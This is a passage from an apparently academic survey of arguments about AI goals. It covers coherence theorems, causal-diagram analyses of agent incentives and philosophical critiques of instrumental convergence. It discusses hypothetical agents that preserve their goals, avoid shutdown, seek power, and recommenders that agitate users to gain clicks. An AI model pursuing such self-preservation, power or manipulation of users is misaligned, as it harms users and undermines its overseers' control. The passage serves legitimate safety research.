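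Exact consistency also takes a lot of computation. Thirty yes-or-no facts can distinguish more than a billion states of the world, and a system that describes its surroundings in fine detail can't consider every possible state. But it can use a coarser description or approximate the best choice, so Bales doesn't think this difficulty alone settles whether capable agents must maximise expected utility.

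A system with inconsistent preferences may have a reason not to build a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. It would then pay to exchange C for A, even though the original system prefers C.

Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. The remaining claim is that the pressure to avoid exploitation pushes systems closer to expected utility maximisation, mostly in situations they often meet or where someone is likely to take advantage of them. This is a sensible reading of the evidence, but it leaves open how close they will get, which anyone making a prediction that depends on fine differences in expected utility needs to know.

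### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah had raised a different problem in 2018, and it is the reason Bales rejects the third claim. Any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function may depend on the agent's whole history, meaning everything it observes and does. Take any policy π and define

U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one π chooses at that point, and 0 otherwise

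An agent that follows π always produces a history with a utility of 1, whatever chance events occur. No policy can score higher, so the agent maximises expected utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that any record of behaviour is consistent with the theory. Even the agent that paid 3 for swaps that returned it to its starting point maximises expected utility, because its utility function gives 1 to exactly that series of swaps.

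No one can predict an instrumental goal from such a function. A full battery was worth something to the parcel robot only because it made punctual delivery more likely. Under a history function, the robot scores 1 whether it starts with a full battery or a low one, so a full battery is worth nothing extra to it. The same goes for money, information and staying in operation. The function also can't be used to predict whether the robot will visit the charger, because it gives 1 to whatever the robot does, and an observer has to know what that is before writing the function down.

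One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. A robot whose motors are simply wired to twitch would usually be indistinguishable from one whose goal is to twitch as many times as possible. They would behave differently if a joint were overheating and would soon fail for good unless the robot held still for a minute. The robot with the goal would stop, giving up perhaps 60 twitches to save many thousands, while the wired robot would twitch until it broke. Both maximise a utility function, but only the robot with the goal has a reason to look after itself, because its utility depends on future twitches.

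*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but objects that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. One way to restore a connection is to restrict the utility functions that an observer may use. Bales suggests that capable systems may have fairly simple ones, perhaps because these are easier to compute with. This restriction would exclude a function that needs a separate entry for each of a quadrillion histories, but not the wired robot's very simple function, which assigns 1 to twitching at every step and 0 to anything else. To restore the connection, the function must therefore also concern outcomes that the agent could bring about in different ways, not just the actions it takes.

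Training may provide that restriction. If developers score a delivery system by whether parcels arrive, a system that drives in circles gets low scores, and training changes it, even though the circling maximises some history function. This is a good reason to expect such systems to develop preferences about outcomes, but it comes from how people train them, not from the axioms. Shah doesn't dispute it, and in his exchange with Thornley he wrote that there are plausible arguments for expecting goal-directed AI, and that they don't rest on coherence.

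Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a larger role for the exploitation argument. She defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues against Shah that coherence pushes agents towards it. The push is easiest to see in an agent that already cares about some outcomes but pursues them inconsistently, because it has something to lose. The wired robot loses nothing by its own standards when it breaks, so it is hard to see what would push it.

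A utility function like that of Omohundro's chess robot is restricted enough to yield predictions. Bales points out that it sets no limit on where, when or how many games the agent wins, and he and Richard Ngo, who has also written on AI risk, connect such broad goals with survival and resource acquisition. Predictions also require restrictions on the agent's beliefs. Suppose an observer knows that the parcel robot cares only about punctual delivery, but can assign it any beliefs. The observer can explain a trip to the charger by assuming the robot gives the detour a 0.8 chance of leaving enough time. If the robot drives past the charger instead, the observer can explain that by changing the figure to 0.6.

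### What the prediction needs

Bales wonders whether we might learn more from a system's likely goals than from the expected utility model, though he would keep the model as one of several. Much of the reasoning about instrumental goals doesn't require it. The parcel robot charged because that raised its chance of punctual delivery from 0.6 to 0.72. Any agent that prefers a higher chance of success to a lower one would do the same, including one that breaks the independence axiom by giving the common answers to the Allais problem. Utilities become necessary when the options are closely matched and there are more than two possible outcomes, such as a parcel arriving on time, arriving late or being lost.

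An agent with incomplete preferences can also have instrumental goals. Suppose a robot can deliver either a parcel or a letter but not both, and has a preferential gap between them. No single utility function represents its preferences. Suppose also that charging takes no time and raises the chance of delivering whichever item it picks from 0.6 to 0.9. For either item, charging first is then better than not charging. An observer can predict that the robot will charge, but not which item it will carry. Thornley's shutdown design relies on a different preferential gap, between short futures and long ones.

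The preferences also have to last as long as the plan. Suppose the original parcel robot expects a 25% chance of losing interest in the parcel if it charges first, and no such risk if it leaves at once. By its current preferences, charging is worth 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54, so it leaves with a low battery. It would charge only if the chance of losing interest were below one sixth.

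## Reading incentives from causal diagrams, 2019–2024

Predicting whether the parcel robot would charge its battery required exact probabilities, which people rarely have for a real system. But they often know what affects what. For example, a website's makers may know that its posts affect readers' opinions and that those opinions affect clicks, without knowing how strongly the posts sway readers. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues set out to infer an agent's incentives from this kind of causal knowledge.

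Research from this period used causal influence diagrams, which have three kinds of node. One diagram models an app that recommends how many calories a user should eat.

| Node | What it stands for | In the app |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the agent chooses | The recommended calorie intake |
| Utility | What the agent tries to maximise | The user's fitness |
| Chance | Anything else that matters | Physical activity, step count |

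An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. Changing the first from outside might therefore change the second, but not the other way round. An arrow into a decision is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it chooses. Arrows never form a loop. Below, square brackets mark the decision, round brackets the utility, and a dotted arrow the information link.

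```
physical activity ──→ step count ····→ [calorie intake] ──→ (fitness)
physical activity ──→ (fitness)
```

A structural causal influence model adds numbers to a diagram by giving each chance and utility node a function. The function computes the node's value from the values of the nodes with arrows into it and a random factor of its own. The decision has no function until the agent picks a policy. After that, the random factors determine the value of every node, so one can ask what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently and the random factors had stayed the same.

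*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these models to define four concepts for an agent that makes a single decision. In the table, a path always follows the direction of the arrows.

| Notion | A variable X has it if | Test on the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could expect more utility by seeing X before it chooses | X could tell the agent something, beyond its other observations, about a utility it can affect |
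| Response incentive | Every optimal policy reacts to some change in X | There is a path from X to the decision, after removing links from useless observations |
| Value of control | The agent could expect more utility by setting X itself | There is a path from X to a utility, after the same removal |
| Instrumental control incentive | Under every optimal policy, the decision's effect on X makes a difference to expected utility | There is a path from the decision through X to a utility |

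Each test is sound, meaning that if a diagram fails it, no functions and probabilities for that diagram can produce the incentive. Each is also complete, meaning that if a diagram passes, at least one set of functions and probabilities produces the incentive. Therefore, no test that uses only the arrows can be more accurate.

### Information and responses

Suppose the fitness app also sees an estimate of walking distance, which the tracker calculates from the step count. The step count is useful because it reflects physical activity, which affects fitness. Since the app already has the step count, the estimate adds no useful information.

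The general rule for such cases is called d-separation. Information can pass between two variables along a chain of causes, or through a common cause, until someone observes the variable in the middle. A common effect blocks information until someone observes it. For example, a burglar and an earthquake can each set off an alarm. Normally, learning about one doesn't change how likely the other is, but once you know that the alarm has rung, learning of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. An observation is useless if the decision and the agent's other observations block every route from it to the utilities that the decision can affect.

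The test for value of information is sound because, if every route is blocked, the observation doesn't change the probabilities of those utilities, so the agent can ignore it without lowering its expected utility.

Completeness is harder to prove. An open route shows only that an observation could change the agent's beliefs, and the oil company's cheaper survey did that without being worth anything. For every open route, Everitt and colleagues had to construct a model in which the observation raises the agent's expected utility. In the simplest model, a coin toss sets S to +1 or −1, and the agent chooses D as +1 or −1 and gets a utility of S × D. If the agent sees the coin, it sets D equal to S and always gets 1. Otherwise its expected utility is 0. For a route through a common effect, the model has two coins. The agent's utility depends on the second, but it sees only the first and whether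 the two match. Neither observation alone gives any information about the second coin, but together they determine it. Everitt and colleagues believe this was the first correct proof of completeness, after a flawed attempt in 1999.

Their main example of a response incentive is a program that predicts applicants' university grades from their gender and high school. In the example, race affects which high school a student attends, and the high school affects the student's education and so her grade. Gender has no effect on grades or schools. The program's utility is its accuracy.

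Suppose that 80% of students from school A get high grades, and 30% of those from school B do. The students belong to two racial groups of equal size. In the first group, 80% attend school A, and in the second, 20% do.

| What the program sees | Best rule | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither race nor school | Predict a high grade for everyone | 55% |
| Race | High for the first group, low for the second | 65% |
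| School | High for school A, low for school B | 75% |
| Both | High for school A, low for school B | 75% |

Race has no value of information for a program that already sees the school, since seeing both gives the same 75%. There is still a response incentive on race, because if a student's race had been different, she might have gone to the other school, and every optimal program would then have predicted a different grade. On the diagram, the path from race through school to the prediction remains after the useless links are removed. The link from gender is one of those removed, so there is no response incentive on gender.

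A policy is "counterfactually unfair" if changing someone's race or gender would change some decision about them. Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal policy is unfair in this sense exactly when there is a response incentive on the attribute. The university can remove the incentive on race by hiding the school from the program, though with these numbers accuracy falls to 55%. Race then has a positive value of information, so any clue to race that leaked into its data would help the program. The result for gender doesn't rule out unfairness, because an optimal program could still use gender to break ties between equally good predictions.

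The test is sound because there is always an optimal policy that uses only useful observations. If X cannot affect any of those, this policy cannot react to X. To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues used the coin again and made the agent's view of it depend on X. When someone sets X to 0, the agent sees a blank, so a policy that matched the coin must sometimes choose differently. Designers may want a response incentive on a shutdown button, so that the system stops when someone presses it.

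### Control that an agent can use

The path in the test for value of control may run through the decision. For example, better firmware would make the fitness tracker's step count more accurate and so improve the app's advice. Control includes making the count follow the user's activity more closely, so the step count has positive value of control even though making the tracker always show 10,000 steps would be worthless. The walking-distance estimate has no value of control, since optimal advice ignores it.

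The proof is similar. If no path leads from X to a utility after the useless links are removed, an optimal policy can ignore whatever X still affects. If a path avoids the decision, each node on it can copy the previous one, so that setting X to 1 instead of 0 raises utility by 1. If the path runs through the decision, control over X lets the agent see the coin.

In 2019 Everitt and colleagues called a positive value of control an "intervention incentive". Carey, Everitt and colleagues objected that this overstated what would shape an agent's behaviour, since it included outcomes the agent could not bring about, such as a chess opponent's immediate resignation. The 2019 account of information had a similar fault, since it included information the agent could not respond to. For example, a pilot whose altitude sensors are beyond repair would benefit from knowing the altitude but cannot respond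 to it.

The broader notion is still useful when the diagram may be incomplete. The 2019 paper mentions a demonstration that the right sequence of moves can make the game Super Mario run arbitrary code. A diagram of the game would probably omit the arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps score.

The instrumental control incentive requires that X is both useful and within reach. Let o be what the agent has observed and d some alternative decision. The incentive is present if, for every optimal policy,

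E[U with X as it would be under d | o] ≠ E[U | o]

On the left, the agent acts as usual, but X takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen d. The comparison isolates the part of the decision's effect that goes through X.

The two sides are equal if the decision cannot affect X, because X then has the same value under d, and also if X cannot affect utility. The test is therefore sound. To show that it is also complete, let the decision be 0 or 1 and let every node on the path copy the one before it. An optimal agent chooses 1 and gets utility 1, but the agent would get 0 if X instead took its value under decision 0.

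A question-answering system rewarded for correct predictions shows how the two notions differ. If investors trust its prediction that a company will go bankrupt, they may pull out and make the prediction true, so the system may have an incentive to influence the world. Armstrong suggested tossing a coin after each question. After heads, people read the answer and the reward is 0 whatever happens. After tails, nobody reads the answer until its accuracy has been scored. Under the 2019 test, the system still has an intervention incentive after tails, because the state of the world affects its reward. It has no instrumental control incentive after either result, because the path from answer to world to reward is missing an arrow in both cases.

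### Opinions and clicks

Everitt and colleagues' other main example is a system that uses a model of the user's original opinions to choose posts, aiming to get as many clicks as possible. The posts can change her opinions, and her later opinions affect what she clicks on.

```
original opinions ──→ model of the user ····→ [posts]
original opinions ──→ later opinions
[posts] ──→ later opinions ──→ (clicks)
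[posts] ──→ (clicks)
```

The path from posts through later opinions to clicks passes the test for an instrumental control incentive. Suppose the user starts out moderate, balanced posts keep her moderate, and angry posts agitate her. The table gives her clicks for each combination.

| Posts | She is moderate | She is agitated |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 9 |
| Angry | 4 | 8 |

The user clicks more on balanced posts whether or not her opinions have shifted. But the system gets 5 clicks by showing balanced posts and 8 by showing angry ones, because angry posts shift her opinions in a way that makes her click more. If it showed angry posts and her opinions stayed moderate, it would get only 4. Since this differs from 8, the system does have an instrumental control incentive on her opinions, which the diagram alone shows only to be possible. It has no such incentive on her original opinions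 or its model of them, because the choice of posts cannot affect either, though both have a positive value of control.

The designers can't easily stop posts from affecting opinions, but they can change the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Balanced posts then score 5 and angry posts 4, so the system shows balanced ones. The user's later opinions no longer affect the reward, which removes the incentive to change them. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it looks for posts that suit her.

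This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts. In the website's records, readers of angry posts tend to be agitated, so a model trained on those records might predict 8 clicks for angry posts and 5 for balanced ones, and this would restore the old behaviour. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict clicks on a post shown by itself.

Removing the system's incentive to change a user's opinions does not guarantee that they stay the same. If her original tastes favoured angry posts, the system would show them and might agitate her further as a side effect. Carey and colleagues add that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable is a proxy for it, since an incentive on the proxy can lead to the same decisions.

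Later work applies the same test to training methods. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", compares an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with a myopic one that counts only the rewards for its current step. The ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward. The myopic agent has this incentive only on the current state and its rewards, because no path to a reward it counts runs through a later state. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies the diagrams to the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

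### Incentives and intentions

An incentive concerns what optimal policies could gain or lose through a variable. Ward and colleagues asked instead why a particular agent chose the policy it did. Their formal definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative. The agent intended a set of outcomes if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | the alternative, with those outcomes fixed as π would make them]

and no smaller set would satisfy this. This puts into symbols their test for telling a means from a side effect.

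The parcel robot example shows why the two notions can differ. Charging fills the battery but uses up time. When the detour to charge left enough time with probability 0.8, charging first had an expected utility of 0.72, compared with 0.6 for leaving at once.

| Variable | Robot charges, but the variable is as if it had left at once | Robot leaves at once, but the variable is as if it had charged |
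|---|---|---|
| Battery level | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.9 |
| Time left | 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |

Both figures in the first column, which tests for an incentive, differ from 0.72, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive on its battery and on its time. In the second column, which tests for an intention, only the battery's figure reaches 0.72, so the robot intends to fill its battery but does not intend to lose time. Losing time is a drawback of the plan, and an instrumental control incentive covers drawbacks as well as benefits. The second test is therefore the better test of what the robot is trying to do.

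Requiring the smallest set of outcomes still allows an agent to act for several reasons at once. Ward and colleagues imagine Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax. Suppose that each benefit is worth 6 to her and the donation costs 10, so that she gains 8 overall. If she were guaranteed one benefit without donating, she would get 6 by keeping her money, so she would still prefer to donate. If she were guaranteed two, she would get 12 and would prefer not to donate. Any two benefits therefore form a smallest set, and since each benefit belongs to such a pair, she intends all three. Ending up on the charity's mailing list belongs to no smallest set, so it is a side effect.

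Intentions depend on what the agent believes. A recommender that has never learned that posts can change opinions cannot intend to change opinions, even if its environment gives it an incentive to. The definition also separates lucky outcomes from intended ones. If a user falls asleep with a video running, the system gets its watch time without having intended her to watch on that occasion, because she would have "watched" whatever it showed.

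Ward and colleagues proved that the same graphical test applies to intentions and instrumental control incentives. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to a utility, and for every diagram with such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some model and policy. Battery level and time both lie on such paths, so the diagram can't distinguish what the robot aims for from what it gives up to get it.

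The definition gives a doubtful answer when a means works only together with the action that causes it. With the clicks in the table, the recommender intends to agitate the user, because balanced posts would get 9 clicks if she were agitated anyway. Suppose instead that agitated users give balanced posts only 4 clicks. The system still shows angry posts for 8 clicks, and the incentive on her opinions remains. But balanced posts would no longer do as well as angry ones even if she were certain to be agitated, so by the definition the system does not intend to agitate her. That seems wrong, since angry posts get more clicks only because she is agitated.

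An observer usually can't inspect a system's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the system would choose optimally after any such guarantee and switches policy only when it strictly gains.

They applied this version to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During one agent's training, the coin had always been at the far end. When they put the coin right in front of this agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for running there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route.

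Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana" and explained that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys until the user said the word, then moved on to bananas, as one would expect if "monkey" was an instrumental goal. In another test, it translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but the test is reliable only if the observer can fix one outcome without changing anything else. The added sentence may also have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or made it put more weight on avoiding harm.

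### What the arrows leave out

A diagram that passes a test shows only that an incentive is possible. If the user clicked equally often in either mood, the diagram would still contain the path through her opinions, but the incentive would be gone. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the tests cannot compare the strength of two incentives. A recommender that gains one click in a million by agitating people has the same diagram as one that gains half its clicks that way.

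A 2019 paper suggested that false alarms, where a diagram allows an incentive that the agent doesn't have, might be rare. If a diagram allows two variables to depend on each other, they do so for almost all choices of probabilities, and a similar result could probably be proved for incentives. This is plausible for instrumental control incentives, which usually disappear only if two expected utilities happen to be exactly equal. It doesn't hold for the value of information. With the oil company's figures, a survey is worthless at every accuracy from 50% to almost 61%, so the false alarm occurs across a whole range of probabilities.

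A diagram can also indicate a possible incentive that does not exist, because its arrows are fixed. If the coin toss for the question-answering system becomes a node in a single diagram, that diagram needs both the arrow from answer to world and the arrow from world to reward, although the two never operate together. The test is then positive for an incentive that the coin toss rules out. A decision tree can represent the two cases separately, but it soon grows large.

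The results are weaker for agents that make several decisions. A modeller can cover Markov decision processes by treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision. But if each node stands for the complete state at one time step, nearly every later node lies between the policy and some reward. The test then gives the same answer for all of them, so the modeller has to split the state into parts, such as the key and the door, to learn anything more specific.

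Another approach is to assume a policy for the later decisions and analyse only the first. The answer then depends on the assumed policy, since an agent that will never open the door has no reason to pick up the key. For such cases, *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) uses a 2003 definition under which one decision relies on another if changing the rule for the second can change which rule is best for the first. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2019 that the standard test for value of information could miss useless observations when an agent forgets what it knew at earlier decisions. Chris van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt published a complete test in 2022, but only for "soluble" diagrams, roughly those in which one can work out the best decisions one at a time.

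The modeller also has to get the arrows right, and data on the system's behaviour may not be enough for that. In the website's records, balanced posts go with moderate users and 5 clicks, and angry posts with agitated users and 8. A diagram without the arrow from opinions to clicks fits these records equally well and predicts the same clicks for every policy, but in that diagram the system has no incentive to influence opinions. To decide between the diagrams, someone would have to change users' opinions in some other way and count their clicks. Everitt, Fox and colleagues make the general point in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that one can infer some incentives only from a causal model. Designers already know some of the arrows, because they decide what the system observes and what it gets rewards for.

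Recent work addresses parts of this problem. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) extends the diagrams to several agents who are unsure of the causal structure. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for adding utility nodes to a causal diagram. A variable that has no value of its own gets no utility node, though it may still matter as a means. The procedure needs the causal structure and the values as inputs.

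Finally, the modeller must know the utility. Everitt and colleagues illustrated this in 2019 using a dispute over admissions at Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. They imagined two universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. One wants to fill the right number of places in each department, and the other secretly wants fewer women. Gender affects admission by the same path in both, but only the second university has a reason to infer gender from that choice. An outsider who sees the admissions process but not the objective cannot tell which diagram to draw. The makers of a trained system know the reward they used, but the system may have learned a different goal, as the warehouse robot example shows.

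## What can be predicted when the final goal is unknown, 2024–2026

Someone who doesn't know a system's utility function can still try to predict its behaviour from what would help with almost any goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom did. Since 2024, several philosophers have asked how far such predictions can go when nothing is known about the goal.

### From useful to pursued

Bostrom infers what an agent is likely to do from what would help it. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help Gallow, for example, but he doesn't value the money enough to spend the time it would take to become one.

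Thorstad separates the claims in the same way and adds a stronger one. He thinks anyone who argues that power-seeking machines would disempower humanity must defend the stronger claim. The table gives his names for the claims, with money as the example.

| Claim | Content | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Some things would make success more likely for a wide range of goals | Money would help most people |
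| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things | Most people work for pay |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would disempower humanity permanently and catastrophically | Hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world |

Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. To argue that the usefulness of power would lead a machine to cause a catastrophe, one would have to show that the machine cares so little about the consequences that it would accept the disempowerment of humanity to gain power.

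The word "incentive" can express either claim. "The agent has an incentive to acquire resources" can mean that the agent would be better off with more resources, or that acquiring them is rational. Gallow complains that people argue for the first claim, which is easier to establish, and then draw conclusions that require the second. When the parcel robot had only a 0.6 chance of having enough time for the detour, it had an incentive to charge in the first sense but not in the second.

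Some people have suggested to Gallow that the gap would close for a superintelligent machine, because getting resources would cost it so little. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires. That seems only partly right. Whatever its goal, a machine that can collect in a minute what takes a person a year gives up less of what it could otherwise have done with the time. But how much losing that minute matters still depends on the goal, and for some goals it matters a lot.

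If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without any drawbacks, then power is useful by definition. Gallow points out that birthday candles are useful in the same sense if having them has no drawbacks, yet nobody expects superintelligent robots to carry birthday candles.

### What it is to promote a goal

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions even the claim that acquiring resources is useful for almost any goal. Almost everyone accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. Philosophers have long looked for actions that promote nearly every goal, usually to support reassuring conclusions. On a common reading of Kant, people with limited abilities will sometimes need help whatever they want, so they have a reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls based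 part of his theory of justice on "primary goods" that rational people would want whatever their idea of a good life. Bostrom's conclusion is much less reassuring, and it requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal.

The usual account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Sharadin tests three possible baselines on the example of Artie, who first wants a university job and then wants tenure.

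| Comparison | Case that causes trouble |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Artie will get the job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it can't be more likely to succeed than doing nothing |
| Not doing that particular action | A letter to the chair or to the dean would certainly get Artie the job, and if he doesn't write to the chair he will write to the dean. Writing to the chair therefore makes success no more likely, though it guarantees success |
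| The moment before the action | Artie will probably publish regularly, so his chance of tenure is already 91%. Publishing now and then gives him 75%, so it counts as working against his goal, though never publishing would give him 0.1% |

Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only compared with a particular alternative. Publishing occasionally promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

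Bostrom's premise must then also name an alternative to acquiring resources. Acquiring extreme amounts rather than none would promote almost any goal, but this matters only if a machine has to choose between the two. Sharadin gives the analogy of Brett, who would do better at almost anything by eating people than by eating poison. That is no reason to fear Brett unless he is likely to have nothing else to eat. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate amounts would be dangerous, but many goals don't provide one. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

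According to a rival account, an action promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal more closely. For example, someone who has counted 99% of the sand on a beach is closer to counting it all than someone who has counted half. Sharadin argues that this account doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion either.

Expected utility maximisers already make the comparison that Sharadin asks for, because they choose the best of all their options. Arbital's test for convergence also requires this comparison. For these agents, the force of the objection therefore depends on how many goals are like buying the gum. Bostrom's answer for modest goals was a machine that wanted only 32 paperclips but kept using resources to check that it had them. This answer doesn't apply to the gum, which has to be bought right now, so an agent that stopped to get rich first would be too late. With a modest goal and no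 deadline, extra resources might still make success very slightly more likely, and on the probabilistic account even that counts as promoting the goal. Sharadin thinks such reasons to acquire resources would usually be extremely weak, though his argument doesn't depend on this.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow tests the claim about pursuit directly. He represents an agent's desires by a function that gives a number D(W) to each possible world W, meaning each way things could turn out as far as the agent knows. He then draws the function at random, subject to three conditions:

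- The expected value of D(W) is the same number, μ, for every world.
- D(W) is as likely to be above μ by any given amount as below μ by the same amount.
- Learning how much the agent likes some worlds gives no information about how much it likes others.

The conditions represent complete ignorance of what the agent wants. Gallow thinks it is a fair objection that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than something picked at random, but he sets the objection aside to see what follows from the conditions.

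Bostrom claimed only that most goals give an agent reason to improve its mind, develop technology and hoard resources, so a few easily imagined exceptions don't refute him. For example, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery shop as soon as possible has no need to do any of these things. Trying would be irrational, because you would wait longer for your milk.

Gallow's first two propositions concern a single choice. If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. Any available act can also be better than every alternative for some desires, if the description of each world includes which act the agent chose. Gallow calls this a "grand world" decision. Without that information, some acts could never be better than all the others. For example, an agent that could bring about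 any world for certain would never have to gamble to get its favourite. With that information included, an agent might prefer the gamble because it likes not knowing what will happen.

His third proposition is that an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse. Inverting the desires around μ, so that a world 3 above μ becomes a world 3 below it, reverses the agent's preference between A and B, and the inverted desires are exactly as likely as the originals. There is therefore no bias in a single choice between two acts. If we know only that one of the acts is to seize a power station, we should expect the agent to choose it half the time.

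### Leaving less to chance

When there are more than two options, some can be more likely than others to come out on top. Suppose act A leads to one world for certain, B leads to either of two worlds with equal probability, and C leads to any of four. Gallow assumes for this result that the value of every world comes from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ. The expected utility of an act is an average over the worlds it could lead to, and averages vary less than single values. The standard deviation of the expected utility of A is

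σ × √(Σ P(W | A)²)

where the sum runs over the possible worlds.

| Act | Equally likely worlds | Standard deviation, if σ = 1 | Probability of being the best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 38% |
| B | 2 | 0.71 | 33% |
| C | 4 | 0.5 | 29% |

Act A is the most likely of the three to be very good, which helps it beat both rivals. For the same reason, it is also the most likely to be the worst. Gallow proves that, when values are normally distributed, an act in a grand world decision is more likely to be best the less it leaves to chance. He also proves, without assuming normality, that each of n available acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

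These biases don't make any particular act likely. As Gallow says, a person who has to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

### Keeping desires and keeping choices

Gallow finds two more biases in agents that choose more than once. Philosophers disagree about how such agents should take their later choices into account. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will choose later and plans around that, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A "resolute" agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, so a resolute Ulysses could have listened to the sirens untied and then sailed home.

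Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day for ten days. It can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next, but on the tenth day it has to take what is offered. If all the prizes are equally likely to be its favourite, it takes the first with probability 1/10 and waits with probability 9/10. A resolute agent usually waits because nine of its ten plans begin that way, while a sophisticated agent does so because it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. Both are biased towards choices that leave them more options later, and the arithmetic is the same as for Turner and colleagues' junction with nine lasting states and an off switch.

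The same reasoning gives a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between a and b, and can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. The relevant worlds are those in which it keeps its desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If the values of these worlds come from the same distribution, there is a 2/3 probability that the best is one in which the agent keeps its desires. Keeping them lets the agent choose whichever outcome it now prefers, whereas changing them commits it to a. The calculation assumes that the agent judges the change by its present desires. Because of the timing problem, it is unclear whether rationality requires this.

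The bias towards keeping one's present goal also has exceptions. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes it want only to press the left one. The agent can keep its present goal only by never pressing the left button, so it does better to let the goal change.

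### Survival and resources

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. The bias against leaving things to chance may even make some of them less likely. An agent can't easily foresee what it will choose after improving its own mind, and keeping a new and disruptive machine running may make the future less predictable than shutting it down would.

He also doesn't think that a bias towards having more choices is a bias towards staying alive. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If there are at most two rounds and values are drawn from the same normal distribution, the probability that the agent starts by playing roulette is about 64%, because two of its three plans begin that way.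 More rounds would raise this probability.

He also doubts that a random agent would want to be rid of humanity. People might threaten the agent's survival and so its future choices. But other agents tend to force decisions on us, and a universe without them might offer fewer choices. A plan to exterminate people could also leave a great deal to chance, since it would depend on how they responded.

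The roulette example shows that keeping choices open can conflict with survival, but only because the dangerous option is the one that leads to further choices. More often, survival is what keeps choices open. If shutting down ends all choices and staying on leaves many open, a random agent in Gallow's model is biased towards staying on, just as it is biased towards waiting for the other nine prizes. Gallow concludes that for most of the means on Bostrom's list, there are some decisions in which a random agent is no more likely than not to pursue them. There could still be a bias towards survival in most of the decisions a machine would really face. Gallow assigns no probabilities to decisions, because he sees no natural way to do so, and his results therefore don't establish how common either kind of decision is.

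### Power as a set of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney defends a version of the claim that Gallow doubts. He considers power in general rather than a list of separate means, and asks whether a "random agent" would choose more of it. Such an agent maximises expected utility over a finite list of outcomes and picks at random between options that tie. Its utility function comes from a probability distribution that satisfies three conditions:

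- Any way of assigning utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities in a different order.
- Every region of possible utility functions has some probability, however small.
- The probability that the agent finds all outcomes equally good is zero.

Tarsney deliberately assumes nothing else about the distribution. He then defines three strengths of convergence for a ranking of situations. Suppose a random agent must choose between two situations, one ranked above the other. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher one as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it always chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every distribution that satisfies the conditions.

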